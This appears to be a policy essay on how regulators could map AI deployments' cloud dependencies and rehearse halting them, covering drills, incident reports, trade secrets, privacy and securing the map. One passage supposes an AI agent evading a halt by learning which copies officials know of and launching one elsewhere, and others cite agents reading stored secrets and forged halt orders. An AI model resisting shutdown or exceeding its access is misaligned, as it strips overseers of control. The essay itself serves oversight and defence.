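Regulators can use every outage to test a dependency map. The map implies in advance which services should fail when a given part fails, and regulators can compare that list with the services that did fail. If a service failed unexpectedly, that suggests the map is missing a dependency. If a service unexpectedly kept working, it may have a second route that a halt would also have to close.

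European financial firms already file the kind of reports a dependency map would need. They reported 3,383 major incidents in the first year of DORA, about 0.18 per firm, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). About a third of the incidents had effects across borders, and only a tenth concerned cybersecurity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that suppliers and other third parties caused nearly a third of all the incidents. A regulator could use these incidents, more than a thousand in total, to check recorded dependencies against real failures. Pillsbury also says that firms in different countries report inconsistently, so some of these checks would be unreliable.

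The reports that AI developers must file in California, and soon in New York, could serve the same purpose if they covered how the developer halted the system as well as the harm it caused. A developer could state which copies it stopped, in what order, how long each took to stop, and whether anything restarted. Regulators would soon have actual halt times instead of estimates.

### Halt drills

Without planned tests, the first test of a particular route may be a real emergency. Pendleton and colleagues recommend exercises that include people from outside the cloud companies, partly to stress-test contingency plans. In Britain, the four designated companies already have to run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly, according to Tech Monitor. Those tests concern keeping services running, but regulators could add a test of halting an AI deployment.

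Nobody needs to switch off a model that hospitals use in order to practise. The developer could install a small, harmless test model everywhere the real one runs, with the same routing and restart rules, and then halt that. A drill might go like this:

1. At a time the companies do not know in advance, a regulator calls the emergency contacts and measures how long it takes to reach someone with authority at each.
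2. Staff authenticate the order, and refuse a second one that the regulator has deliberately forged.
3. Each company halts the test model and reports when it has finished.
4. The regulator keeps sending requests by every known route for several hours, in case a copy restarts.
5. The companies repeat the halt while pretending that their usual control plane is unavailable.
6. They bring the test model back in stages.

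The first and third steps give ordering and executing times for each host. The fourth would have exposed the standby copies in the worked example, provided the drill included the security company and turned off its copy of the test model.

A drill of this kind is limited because the test model does not resist, nobody is inconvenienced by its absence, and the cloud is working normally. The drill also cannot reveal a copy that nobody included in it. A good result therefore shows only that the known routes work on an ordinary day, but that is still better evidence than having a route described in a document and never tested.

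### Whether the map is worth the trouble

Rhea Siers, a former American intelligence official, opposes adding another layer of compliance to sectors such as finance that already have heavy and overlapping reporting duties. She would rather have regulators check whether companies' backup arrangements work, and have companies include the failure of a dominant supplier in their exercises (Siers 2025, *How Better Governance Can Mitigate Future Digital Outages*). The scale of DORA supports her concern about the compliance burden. The consultancy EY reports that the 2024 trial alone recorded more than 25,000 contracts with about 10,000 suppliers.

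A map for halting AI could be far smaller. It would start with perhaps a dozen developers and their hosts, and regulators could take the list of dependent banks from existing registers. Hospitals and utilities would have to file a short new report on which models they rely on for essential work and what they would do without them. They need those answers for ordinary outages too. In autumn 2026 the EU's financial authorities again named external dependencies as a key vulnerability, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026). Siers's preference for exercises also fits with halt drills, which test the map and the backups together.

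Stale data is a more serious problem, because AI companies change hosts and sellers quickly. A map that regulators updated once a year could have missed the spread of OpenAI's models to other clouds' marketplaces in 2026. Even a low error rate matters when a halt depends on many entries. If each entry is correct with probability 0.98, the chance that all the entries are correct is about 90 per cent for five entries and about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰) for 20.

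Much of the fast-changing information already exists in the developer's own software, since its router needs the location of each copy to send requests there. Regulators could keep only the slow-changing part, such as the names of hosts, contacts and dependent hospitals, and have the right to a live list of copies on demand. The developer would need to keep a recent backup of that list outside the systems it describes, in case they were down. The list would not include copies run by private licensees, which the developer's router does not use, so their contracts should require them to report moves within a day or so.

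Companies will also object that the map would reveal trade secrets. A developer's competitors, some of which are also its hosts, would benefit from knowing how much capacity it rents from each cloud. But the map does not need prices, weights or training methods, and it can show that copies exist in a region without giving their number. Pendleton and colleagues point out that cloud companies' customer agreements oblige them to protect customers' information, so a cloud company may be unable to hand it over voluntarily. A law could authorise the disclosure and let each host see only the entries it would have to act on.

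The privacy of cloud customers is harder to protect without missing some attackers. A rule that made every customer explain what it was running would expose journalists, researchers and ordinary businesses to surveillance, and a government could use the results to find and cut off its critics. Limiting verification to customers who rent hundreds of AI chips would spare nearly all of them. But an attacker running an open-weight model on a few servers, and so below that limit, might be able to mount an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face. Lowering the limit would catch more attackers but would also mean watching many more innocent people.

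A reasonable compromise is to leave smaller customers' records with the cloud companies. After an incident, investigators could get a court's permission to obtain only the entries showing who had rented a given machine at a given time. This would be slower than searching a central register, so courts would need a judge on call at night.

The most troubling objection to the map is that attackers would want it. A criminal could use it to find the region that the most banks depend on, or the login system that every halt requires. An AI agent trying to avoid a halt could learn which copies officials knew about and start one somewhere else. Someone who knew the right name and telephone number could also make a more convincing forged call.

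To limit these risks, the map should record who can cancel each credential but not the credential itself. OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in July, and a government database of emergency access codes would be a more valuable target. Each company could keep the detailed instructions for its own part, while the regulator kept only the connections between companies. Regulators could store the combined map on computers with no internet connection, keep a printed copy for emergencies, and record everyone who opened it.

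Keeping the map offline would make it slower to update and use, and a determined state might still steal it. But attackers can already work out many of the large dependencies from public outage reports, such as AWS's accounts of its failures. Officials can read the same reports. They still lack the contacts, the restart rules and the list of hospitals to warn, which they need more than attackers do.
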